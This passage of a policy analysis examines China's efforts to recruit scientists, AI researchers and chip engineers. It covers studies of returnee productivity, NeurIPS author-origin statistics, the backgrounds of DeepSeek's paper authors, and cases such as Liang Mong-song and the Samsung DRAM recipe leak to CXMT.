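The choice of comparison group matters too. A December 2021 abstract from the same project, *Bootstrapping Science?* (Draca, Ash and colleagues, 2021), reported a large boost for recruits and a 2 percent loss of output among their new colleagues. Seven months later the team found no net gain for recruits and a gain for their colleagues. Slides from April 2024, also titled *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2024), kept the dip and recovery but also compared recruits with people who had turned down the award. In that comparison, recruits published about 10 percent more, with a margin of error that includes zero. The most believable pattern in all this work is an early dip followed by higher output from the fourth year, but the size of the net gain is still uncertain.

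### What colleagues gained

Governments that pay for returning scientists also hope that the scientists' new colleagues will learn from them. Ash and colleagues compared scientists in 751 departments that received a recruit with scientists in other departments of the same universities and with scientists in the same fields elsewhere. After the first recruit arrived, the recruit's colleagues each published about 0.1 more papers a year, compared with an average of 3.4. Their citations did not measurably change, and the share of their papers in the top tenth of journals fell slightly.

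The gain was small, but it seems to come from learning. The share of colleagues' papers that received funding did not rise, and colleagues in the recruit's own subfield were the most likely to write papers with the newcomer. Almost the whole effect came from recruits with foreign doctorates rather than those who had trained in China and gone abroad only afterward, which fits the idea that a returnee brings know-how the department lacks. According to the 2024 slides, however, the program did not change the trend of Chinese science, and good departments mostly became bigger.

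In mathematics, the recruits may have reduced their colleagues' output. Jia and Fleisher (2020), in *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars*, studied the mathematics departments of the C9 League, China's most elite group of universities. Existing faculty in departments that received recruits had about 15 percent fewer papers and citations than faculty in departments that did not. Jia and Fleisher link the decline to a lack of joint work between the newcomers and existing staff. They also cite earlier research finding that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after 1992 reduced the output of American mathematicians in the same specialties.

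### Returnees with and without a grant

The largest study of scientists returning to China includes them whether or not the state paid them to return. Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou examined more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals from 2003 to 2022 by over 1.2 million scholars. They inferred ethnicity from names and counted ethnically Chinese authors as returnees when their affiliation changed from a foreign institution to one in China. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarizes their 2026 working paper in *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. The annual number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 scientists returned in all, more than half of them from the United States. Over about the same period, the share of papers with at least one author based in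 China rose from 4 to 27 percent.

The scientists who return have also become stronger. For 1998 to 2006, *Skilled flows and selectivity of Chinese scientists at global leading universities* reports that returnees came disproportionately from the weaker part of those who had studied abroad. Ru and colleagues compared the more-cited and less-cited halves of Chinese scientists in the United States. The difference between the two halves in the likelihood of returning moved by about 3 percentage points in favor of the more-cited half between 2003 and 2022. Chemistry produced nearly all of that change, and the three fields differ in other ways:

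| Field | Papers with an author in China | Change in the return gap, 2003 to 2022 | Returnees compared with similar scientists who stayed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Nearly half by 2022 | About 5 points toward stronger scientists | Did better |
| Physics | Much slower growth | Smaller | Ahead of Chinese peers, behind non-Chinese ones |
| Life sciences | Slowest growth | Smaller | Fell behind |

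The last row seems to conflict with the *Science* article, in which life scientists were among those who gained the most. But Shi, Liu and Wang counted the papers of award holders, who had money for a laboratory, while Ru and colleagues scored citations for returnees in general. Life scientists who return without a large grant may do worse than those who have one. A big team may also increase the number of papers faster than their influence. Neither study provides the evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

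Ru and colleagues also studied local scientists who worked with returnees. To separate the returnee's contribution from the ordinary benefit of having a foreign coauthor, they included only scientists who had already published with someone outside China. These scientists' citation-based scores rose by about 8 percent in the year of their first paper with a returnee and were about 15 percent higher three years later.

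Even this design leaves room for selection bias, because returnees choose their coauthors and may prefer local scientists whose careers are already taking off. The estimate for whole institutions is even less reliable. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17 percent gain in quality among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign coauthor. It is hard to see why they would gain more than scientists who had written papers with returnees. They may have started from such low scores that a small improvement looks large in percentage terms. Or a university on the rise may hire returnees, better local staff and better students all at once, in which case the estimate would attribute the effects of the whole expansion to the returnees. Ash and colleagues, who compared departments within the same university, found no citation gain.

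Citation counts also depend on researchers' connections. Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, found that papers by Chinese researchers abroad were more likely than other foreign papers to cite work done in China, and that papers from China were more likely to cite theirs in return. A scientist who moves to China, which has the world's fastest-growing community of authors, may therefore collect more citations without doing better work. Counting papers avoids that problem but gives a minor result the same weight as a discovery.

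Xie and Freeman conclude that researchers who stayed abroad helped China catch up between 2000 and 2015. A researcher's return therefore added to Chinese science only what they did in China beyond what they would have contributed from abroad.

### How many would have come anyway

None of these estimates measures how many people moved because of the program, but figures from Ash and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Of the 3,589 people selected, 3,083 took up the post. If P₀ is the share who would have moved to China without the award, the program caused 3,083 − 3,589 × P₀ moves. That is about 2,370 moves if P₀ is 20 percent, 1,290 if it is 50 percent, and 210 if it is 80 percent.

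Nobody knows P₀, but there is some evidence about it. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) reports that 85 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in 2010 were still in the United States five years later. That would put P₀ near 15 percent for an ordinary graduate. Applicants differed from ordinary graduates, however, because each had to be nominated by a Chinese employer. Many also had Chinese doctorates and temporary research posts abroad, and may have planned to go home anyway.

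Many scientists returned without the award. Huang and colleagues put the program's total at about 4,000 people. Even if all of them were among Ru and colleagues' nearly 10,000 returnees, more than half of that group came home without this grant, though some would have had another. Cao and colleagues cite official figures of 3.1 million returnees by 2017, but that total is a poor guide here because most held bachelor's or master's degrees and would never have qualified.

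The closest thing to a direct test comes from mathematics, where Jia and Fleisher compared hiring before and after the program began. Across 24 leading departments, the share of new faculty with doctorates from top-50 departments outside China nearly tripled, and in the C9 universities it nearly quadrupled from 7.4 percent. The increase persisted after they allowed for economic growth and differences between institutions. But award holders made up only 74 of the 365 mathematicians hired after 2010, and new recruits' publication records improved more in the two C9 departments that had hired no award holder before 2016 than in the other five. Chinese mathematics departments were becoming better employers regardless of the program. Some of the foreign-trained hires may also have displaced graduates of China's own best programs, whom the departments became slightly less likely to hire.

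Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that departures accelerated in 2018, when American investigations of Chinese-born scientists began, and also mentions larger research budgets in China. The youth program is therefore only one possible cause of any increase in returns after 2018.

Better data would settle much of this. The ideal comparison group is the people behind the roughly 12,600 unsuccessful applications, especially those who just missed selection, but the authorities published only the winners' names. Ash and colleagues propose using the age limit instead. Scientists aged 39 could apply and otherwise similar scientists aged 41 could not, so a sharp drop in returns to China just above the limit would measure what the award added. The program could be good value for China even if that effect were small. Physics World's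 *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* puts its cost at less than 0.5 percent of the country's academic research budget.

### What remains unknown about AI

Almost none of this evidence concerns AI. Computer science, which includes AI, accounts for about 5 percent of recruits' papers. The journals in Ru and colleagues' study cover chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science, so an AI researcher who returned to Beijing would usually not appear in it. Ash and colleagues rely on journal articles, but AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

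The only direct clue comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that the title brought larger gains in fields including computer science, biology, chemistry and materials, and smaller gains in fields including mathematics. If AI research depends on computers as laboratory sciences depend on reagents, a grant for equipment and students should help. But the largest national grant, about $460,000, can support a good university group and is far too little to train a frontier model.

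The data also omit the outcomes that matter most for frontier AI. A professor with an unremarkable publication record may still train students who later build a model at a company. An engineer may return knowing which training runs fail and never write it down. The named lists end before the current generation of language models, so economists cannot repeat these studies for the people China recruits now.

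## Where Chinese AI researchers work, and who built DeepSeek

The studies of China's returning scientists rely on journal records, which mostly miss AI researchers. Carnegie China, a center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looks for them at NeurIPS, one of the world's three leading AI conferences. In the endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang report that China employed 41 percent of the conference's authors in 2025 and the United States 34 percent. In 2022, the United States employed 46 percent and China 27 percent.

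### Counting authors at NeurIPS

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting. Ma and Yang used AI tools to process a sample of more than 10,000 authors, about 40 percent of the total. They kept the method of the Global AI Talent Tracker, a project of MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* lists the tracker's main questions: where top researchers come from, where they work and what their career paths are.

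The tracker treats the country where a person earned their undergraduate degree as their country of origin. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California therefore counts as US-origin, and a Malaysian who went to college in Beijing counts as Chinese-origin.

The tracker's first edition covered the 2019 conference. Matt Sheehan, who worked on it, and his colleague Sophie Zhuang give its results in a later article. With theirs, the series covers six years (Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, are the source for the first column, and Carnegie China for the other two):

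| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The figures in the 2022 column are somewhat uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang estimate that year's shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. By their figures, the swing toward China since 2022 is about 20 points instead of 26, which is still very large for three years.

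China's gain came about equally from a rise in the share of authors who came from Chinese universities and a rise in the share of those people who worked in China. Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives the share of all authors who were Chinese-origin and worked in China, which rose from 26 percent (0.46 × 0.57) in 2022 to 39 percent (0.57 × 0.69) in 2025. If either share had risen without the other, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 percent.

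The same multiplication shows that China attracts few researchers from elsewhere. Chinese-origin authors working in China make up 39 percent of the conference, and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives China's total as 40.6 percent. The difference is between one and two authors in every hundred who took a first degree in another country and now work in China, and rounding could account for some of those.

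The 69 percent retention rate includes anyone with a Chinese first degree who now works in China, whether they never left or returned after years abroad. A rising rate could therefore come from fewer departures or more returns. Ma and Yang think more people are staying in China. They give two likely reasons, a booming Chinese job market and tighter American visa rules, but their data cannot separate the two.

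American institutions have come to depend more on Chinese graduates. People with Chinese first degrees made up 27 percent of authors at US institutions in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022, according to the Paulson Institute's tracker. Carnegie China reports that the share rose to about 42 percent by 2025. Given the US share of the conference, that means about a quarter of all Chinese-origin authors were working in the United States, down from 56 percent in 2019. Their share of the American workforce still rose because the total number of Chinese-origin authors had grown so much.

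The United States could have gained researchers every year and still seen its share fall if another country was adding them faster. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 38 percent in the year to 2025, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia report.

A count of conference authors is also an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model. It gives a first-year student listed seventh on a paper the same weight as the head of the laboratory. A company that starts keeping its best methods secret will slip in the count without losing any researchers. Peking University replaced Google at the top of Carnegie China's list of institutions, and a change in what Google publishes could be part of the reason. The ranking also depends on the counting method. AI World, a data provider cited by KrASIA, put Tsinghua University first for the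 same conference, with Google second and Peking University third.

Other counts show the same trend. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist that half of the researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. Presenters are a smaller group than authors, which may be why the figure is lower than Carnegie China's 57 percent.

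### What "30 to 1" compares

Carnegie China's most quoted figure is a ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States for every US-origin researcher working in China. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1.

Press reports have blurred the meaning of the 30-to-1 ratio. The Straits Times wrote that the one researcher in China "made the opposite journey", which many readers will take to mean that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay abroad. The ratio does not count people who go home. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his first degree at Tsinghua and works in Beijing, so he is a Chinese-origin researcher in China and belongs to neither side of the ratio. If a thousand people like him returned next year, the first number would fall without any change in the second.

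The smaller group in the ratio may not be typical Americans either. Because origin here means the country where a researcher earned their first degree, the group includes Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned to work in China.

Very few people with an American first degree do AI research in China, whatever grants the Chinese government offers. If about 14 percent of the sample were Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, that is roughly 1,450 people, and a thirtieth of that is about 50. The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, in which a ratio of 46 to 1 implies about four people with American first degrees working in China for every thousand sampled. Two more per thousand would have moved the ratio to about 30 to 1, so the fall since 2022 is weak evidence that more people are choosing China.

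Carnegie China reports a net "brain gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net "brain drain" of 1,729 for China. These figures match the difference between the number of sampled authors who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there, not the number who moved that year. Someone who moved to California in 2005 is still counted in the American gain.

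### One hundred researchers, six years later

To see how many Chinese-origin researchers return to China, Sheehan and Zhuang followed people from the 2019 sample over time. Of its 675 authors, 100 were Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries.

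Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. More than half of the company researchers were at the seven largest American technology firms.

The 87 percent stay rate over six years is close to the historical rate. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate have stayed long term. With only 100 people in the sample, the margin of error runs from about 79 to 92 percent, which is consistent with a modest rise in departures but not a mass return. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising", and it is more striking because the six years included the pandemic, long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists.

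Everyone in the sample was already in the United States in 2019, so it does not cover people who arrived later and found China's AI industry much stronger when they graduated. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 70 percent of the AI researchers in the student's circle stay in the United States and 30 percent go back to China. One student's impression is poor evidence, but it would be consistent with the 2019 group being more settled than later arrivals.

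Sheehan and Zhuang describe nine of the ten who went to China. Two founded startups, two took leadership positions at large technology companies with a focus on AI, and five became professors at leading universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed founded a company, a much smaller share, while about half of each group became professors. The numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that people go home for an opportunity they could not get abroad, such as running their own company.

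The best known of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who was lead author on widely cited papers at Carnegie Mellon with some of the most influential researchers in the field. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, when he founded Moonshot, but he had already passed up opportunities in the United States when he finished his doctorate in 2019. If his return is dated to 2019, the United States lost him as a new graduate rather than an employee.

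Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are open-weight, and many American startups build their products on them because they perform well and cost less than closed American models. Kimi K3 had impressed experts by July 2026, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *עוד גאון AI עזב את ארה"ב* (2026). One departure out of a hundred produced one of China's leading AI companies. A stay rate doesn't reflect this because it counts everyone equally. It also doesn't reflect the contributions of those who stayed, some of whom may have done as much for American companies.

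American laboratories rely on Chinese researchers. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* that when Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named as joining were immigrants, and seven were born in China. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and that he finds it hard to imagine thefts large enough to match that contribution. His comparison supports continuing to welcome Chinese researchers in general, but it does not settle whether a particular laboratory should worry about a particular employee.

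### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released its V3 and R1 models around the turn of 2025. Their quality surprised investors so much that the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined where the people behind the models had trained in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, published by the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford.

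Zegart and Johnston looked up the names on DeepSeek's first five research papers in OpenAlex, a free catalog of researchers' publications and the institutions named on them. They then put the institutions in date order to reconstruct careers. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026) explains that they repeated this in June 2026 with two more papers, the last of them on the V4 model.

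| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper (the "Key Team") | 31 | 31 |
| Key Team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 known | 10 of 31 |

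More than half of the authors with known affiliations have spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Of the 49 authors with an American affiliation in the 2025 data, 31 had it for only one year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train frontier researchers by itself, and the first row of percentages supports this. The trend is less clear, because the share of researchers with an American affiliation rose from 24 to 30 percent between the two studies, and the Key Team looked less homegrown in the second.

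They also found that DeepSeek's authors were more experienced than early press reports suggested. In 2025 the median author had 249 citations and the median Key Team member had 501, compared with a median of 338 for OpenAI's o1 authors. OpenAI had more highly cited researchers, with a mean of 4,403 citations against DeepSeek's 1,059.

Many of these figures depend on OpenAlex matching names to the right people, which is difficult for Chinese names in Latin letters. The list of American institutions in the 2025 paper includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a fuel cell manufacturer, and ORCID, an organization that issues identity numbers to researchers. These entries more likely come from the catalog merging several people with the same name than from AI engineers with unusual careers.

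Zegart and Johnston appear to have confused two people at DeepSeek with others of the same name. They count Zhenda Xie among their most influential long-stay researchers, with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the optics society Optica. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, which traced the authors' education by hand, found that DeepSeek's Zhenda Xie was educated entirely in China and interned at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. Zegart and Johnston also list a Wenfeng Liang who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder of that name studied at Zhejiang University and ran a hedge fund in China.

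Merging different people's records under one name would overstate both the team's American ties and the citation counts of the people who have them. For example, a profile that combines an AI engineer with a physicist in Los Angeles gains both an American affiliation and the physicist's citations. This may partly explain why the Hoover Institution's update found that the 80 authors with American ties were the most accomplished in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations. College Towns concluded that, apart from a couple of authors, the team had little connection to American higher education.

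Other errors work in the opposite direction. OpenAlex records only institutions that appear on publications, so it misses a master's degree in Boston that led to no paper. The author lists also include people who did not do research. The V3 paper lists 197 authors, of whom 30 labeled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. These 47 people were presumably less likely than the engineers to have studied abroad.

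The homegrown share of the 356 is also uncertain because 85 authors had no known affiliation in 2026. The share would be 65 percent if all of them had purely Chinese careers and 41 percent if none did. It is probably closer to 65 percent, since the ten such authors in the 2025 study had published very little and were probably junior researchers.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Sheehan and Zhuang found that nearly nine in ten Chinese-origin researchers stayed in the United States. Zegart and Johnston found that most of DeepSeek's authors with American experience went back to China, and named retention as one of two problems for American policy. Both findings can be true because the studies sampled different groups.

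Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, and 900 stay while 100 go home. A Chinese company hires 20 of the 100, along with 80 people who never left China. A survey of the original 1,000 would show that 90 percent stayed. A survey of the company's staff would show that a fifth trained in the United States and that all of those returned. The staff survey would give the same result whether 20 or all 1,000 had gone home, because it can't include anyone who stayed in the United States.

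The 70.3 percent figure cannot be a return rate, because the sample was drawn from a Chinese company's papers. The share of the company's researchers living in China should be close to 100 percent, and much of the shortfall probably comes from outdated affiliations and merged names. The same sampling problem affects the update's finding that time spent in the United States did not predict whether someone returned. The sample contains almost no one who stayed abroad, so it cannot show what makes people stay there.

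Studies of DeepSeek are much better evidence about what a frontier laboratory needs, and they show that a company can reach that level with a mostly homegrown staff. Carnegie China's retention figure supports the same conclusion with a far larger sample. Neither shows that DeepSeek could have reached that level without American knowledge, some of which reaches China through joint research. Metz and Tan cite a count by the company alphaXiv, according to which Americans and Chinese have worked together on AI research more often since 2018 than people from any other two countries.

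The studies also cover different years. Sheehan and Zhuang's researchers had reached the United States by 2019, while many of DeepSeek's staff would have chosen a graduate school around then or later. Sheehan and Zhuang believe that the United States is keeping the researchers it has but losing some of its ability to attract new ones. A stay rate can remain at 87 percent for years while fewer researchers arrive.

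### From American laboratories to Chinese companies

A researcher leaving a leading American company for a Chinese rival comes closest to what supporters of denial policy fear. Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, moved to the Chinese internet company Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA. Unlike Yang Zhilin, he had worked at a frontier company, so he could have brought its tacit knowledge with him.

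A different Yao Shunyu left Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in 2025. He wrote in a blog post that he left partly because he strongly disagreed with what he called the company's anti-China statements. He went to Google, so he stayed in the American industry. The two men are easily confused, and a database could merge their careers by mistake.

Private recruiters are looking for others. *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of reporting by Hannah Miao and Jon Emont of the Wall Street Journal, describes headhunters in Beijing who court Chinese-born engineers at Meta, Google and OpenAI. They say recruits can earn Silicon Valley money at home without the difficulties of living in America. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a leading sponsor of NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025. It had a recruiting booth there, as did Ant Group, the shopping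 site Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou.

A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia that it was possible to work at the frontier of AI in China too. The student had also thought about Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, but had heard a rumor that staff there could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. If that was true, the student said, it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company. Restrictions intended to keep technology out of China may make American employers there less attractive than Chinese ones.

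AI researchers in China have many employers to choose from. DeepSeek has lost core contributors to Tencent, ByteDance, the phone maker Xiaomi and DeepRoute, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. The V4 paper lists nearly 300 people in research and engineering and marks ten of them as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, in the past year, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. These moves can spread know-how from one Chinese company to its rivals without any help from the state, whether the company got it from abroad or from its own experiments.

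### Was a state program involved?

None of these studies links a named AI researcher to a talent program. Zegart and Johnston come closest in wording. They call the pattern of studying abroad and returning "state-aligned" and describe international experience as a strategic national investment, but they name no program, award or contract. Affiliation records cannot show who paid for a move. A student who used private money to study in Texas and then took a job in Hangzhou would have the same record as one whom a ministry had sent and recalled.

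They also emphasize the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which they connect to 53 of the authors through its many institutes. The Academy created the Hundred Talents Program, but it also trains large numbers of graduate students. The link is evidence that the Chinese state helped educate DeepSeek's staff, mostly through ordinary public spending on research and universities, but it is not evidence that the state recruited them from abroad.

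The five professors among Sheehan and Zhuang's ten researchers are the most likely to have received state money, since Chinese universities nominate candidates for the national awards. Sheehan and Zhuang do not say whether any of the five had an award, and they attribute departures to visa trouble, a climate of suspicion and the growing strength of China's AI industry. Even if all five had awards, a professorship at a top university might have been enough to attract them without one.

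Researchers who went to companies earn far more from their employers than from any public grant. Top specialists in China can earn 20 million yuan a year, about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews. A Qiming signing bonus is paid only once, and the top of its usual range is a quarter of that salary. A researcher choosing between Google and Tencent would probably see the bonus as a welcome extra.

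Pay does not explain everything, because the most sought-after researchers can earn far more in the United States than the Chinese maximum. Those who leave anyway must value something else, such as seniority, a company of their own, or living near their parents. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, argues that China deliberately appeals to these motives as well. It says national and local programs offer money, while official campaigns also promise status, cultural belonging and a part in the country's development. It is harder to show which of these offers persuaded researchers to move than to describe what the state offers.

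A scientist's earlier ties to China can matter as much as the final job offer. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* looked at prominent Chinese-born scientists who went home and found that many had already held second posts at Chinese institutions for years. Their final move may therefore transfer less knowledge than it seems to, because they were already sharing it with colleagues in China. Talent program contracts were often for part-time posts like these, so a program could have had its effect long before the move was reported in the news. The scientists in the paper were senior academics, mostly outside AI, and their experience may not apply to engineers in their twenties and thirties.

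A name on an award list, a contract, or a university page that mentions the award would supply the missing evidence. Qiming keeps its recipients' names secret, so the absence of a known link is weaker evidence that a recent returnee has none than it would have been ten years ago.

The overseas youth fund usually requires three years' work abroad, which gives a rough upper limit on how many DeepSeek researchers it could have recruited. Only 18 of the 201 DeepSeek authors in Zegart and Johnston's first study had American affiliations lasting two years or more, and three of those with the longest stays were still listed in the United States. Some others may have qualified through work in Britain, Singapore or Australia, and a long stay that produced a single paper would look like a short one in OpenAlex. Other programs have looser rules. But at least 111 of the 201 had no recorded career outside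 China, so a program that recruits people from abroad would have had no reason to approach them.

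## Foreign chip engineers recruited to China

A Chinese company can train a leading AI model with a mostly homegrown staff, but it still needs thousands of export-restricted processors. To make them itself, China needs suitable factories, a supplier of high-bandwidth memory, and machines that print the circuits for both processors and memory. High-bandwidth memory stacks DRAM chips, the kind used for a computer's working memory, to supply data fast enough to keep a processor busy. Chinese organizations recruited engineers from leading foreign companies in all three fields. The chipmaker SMIC hired veterans of TSMC and Samsung, the memory company CXMT hired from Samsung, and a secret state project in Shenzhen hired former employees of the Dutch machine maker ASML.

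Chipmaking depends heavily on tacit knowledge because the process has so many steps. Samsung's recipe for one generation of DRAM has about 600 steps. If each step ruins one chip in a thousand, about 55 percent of the chips survive the whole process. If each ruins one in ten thousand, about 94 percent survive. An engineer who has spent years raising a factory's yield from 55 percent toward 94 percent knows things that aren't in the machines' manuals.

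### Liang Mong-song, from TSMC to Samsung to SMIC

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors that companies such as Nvidia design. Liang Mong-song worked there for nearly 20 years and helped develop its FinFET process, which builds transistors as upright fins so that they leak less current. AppleInsider's *Former TSMC engineer gave secret process technology to Samsung, court rules* reports that he left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion to head all its research. He later became chief technology officer of Samsung's logic chip division. The Taiwanese magazine Business Next credits him with pushing Samsung past TSMC almost single-handedly, which probably overstates one person's role in so large a company.

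TSMC sued Liang, and in May 2014 a Taiwanese court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, although his non-compete agreement had already expired. According to CommonWealth Magazine, Taiwanese courts had never before done this to a senior executive. The Supreme Court upheld the bar only months before it expired. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) reports that the ruling also forbade Liang to disclose information about TSMC's research staff, so that Samsung could not use it to recruit them.

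SMIC had depended on Taiwanese engineers from the beginning. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese executive, founded it in 2000 with a team he hired from TSMC, according to Verdict. Liang joined in 2017 and, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, brought 200 engineers from Samsung.

In a resignation letter in late 2020, Liang wrote that SMIC had gone from developing a 28-nanometer process to developing a 7-nanometer one during his time there. These numbers are labels for successive generations, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Liang was arguing for his own importance, so the letter is better evidence of SMIC's progress than of his contribution to it.

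SMIC later mass-produced 7-nanometer chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, which it could not buy. Factories without them can expose the same layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometer chips with DUV, so SMIC knew the method worked. In 2020 SMIC's 5-nanometer development was waiting for EUV machines. Chen says in a forum post in *Darth Vader in Semiconductor Industry* that SMIC is now advancing toward 5 nanometers anyway, but this is thin evidence of production at useful cost or volume.

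Liang's disputes with SMIC and TSMC were about rank as well as pay. He offered to resign when SMIC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former TSMC chief operating officer, as vice chairman without telling him, saying he no longer felt respected or trusted. CnTechPost's *SMIC co-CEO offers to resign as company hires former TSMC exec* (2020) puts Chiang's salary at $670,000 a year plus an incentive. Liang withdrew his resignation. When Chiang left in November 2021, the Taipei Times (2021) called it the latest upheaval in SMIC's management. Liang gave up his board seat but remained co-chief executive. Accounts of his career attribute his moves to ambition and corporate rivalry, and none mentions a state talent program.

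### The Samsung engineers and CXMT

CXMT, based in Hefei, hired its first two Koreans from Samsung in August 2016. According to ZDNet Korea, they joined a ten-person Korean team and presented CXMT's executives with a plan for 18-nanometer DRAM. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, about $1.1 billion, to become the first company to make that generation of memory.

One of the two, Jeon, had spent 28 years at Samsung, where he estimated the cost of factory equipment. An interpreter for CXMT's chief technology officer had made him the offer, according to 채's *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (2026), which draws on court reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. CXMT offered former Samsung engineers at least twice their old salary after tax, and guaranteed some as much as 3 billion won, about $2 million. Jeon received about 2.9 billion won over six years, according to Pakistan Today's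 *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026).

The most valuable recruit was an engineer named Park, who had worked on Samsung's 18-nanometer process. Prosecutors say that before leaving in September 2016 he copied hundreds of steps onto 12 notebook pages by hand, which leaves no download for security staff to notice. Heekyong Yang reported for Reuters in December 2025 that the notes covered equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to raise the share of working chips.

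Jeon testified that CXMT's first recipe was poor, but that after Park arrived the company quickly completed one with 615 steps and hardly changed their order again. Prosecutors told the appeals court that the earlier version had 536 steps and linked the increase to CXMT's hiring of a specialist in ion implantation, the step that fires atoms into silicon to change its electrical behavior. CXMT then ordered 1.5 trillion won of production line equipment all at once in 2018. Jeon said that no company would take such a risk without a recipe it knew would work, and that he was certain the recipe was Samsung's.

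Jeon's testimony needs some caution because he denied the charges throughout his first trial and apologized only on appeal. In October 2026 he told the court that he had only suspected a leak when the recipe grew. But the case also rests on a presentation file with photographs of Samsung's recipe, which investigators found in 2022 after seizing a server in a different case.

Most of the other defendants say they did not know the recipe was stolen and that the Korean engineers had pooled what they remembered from their careers. This defense raises the question of where tacit knowledge ends and trade secrets begin. Jeon first claimed that engineers could reconstruct such a recipe from memory, then told the appeals court that they could not. His second answer is easier to believe. Engineers may remember the difficult steps in their own areas, but a complete sequence of 600 steps with the conditions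 for each more likely came from a document than from memory.

In 2023, CXMT became the first Chinese company, and the fourth in the world, to mass-produce 18-nanometer DRAM. Prosecutors say that the stolen technology also laid the groundwork for its work on high-bandwidth memory, which matters more for AI. Even with the recipe, CXMT needed seven years because it had to adapt and test each step on its own equipment. Son, Lee and Kim (2026) write in *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* that it also acquired patents that originated with the German memory maker Qimonda and hired people from Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwanese companies. Investigators found that it had also obtained technology from South Korea's SK Hynix through a supplier.

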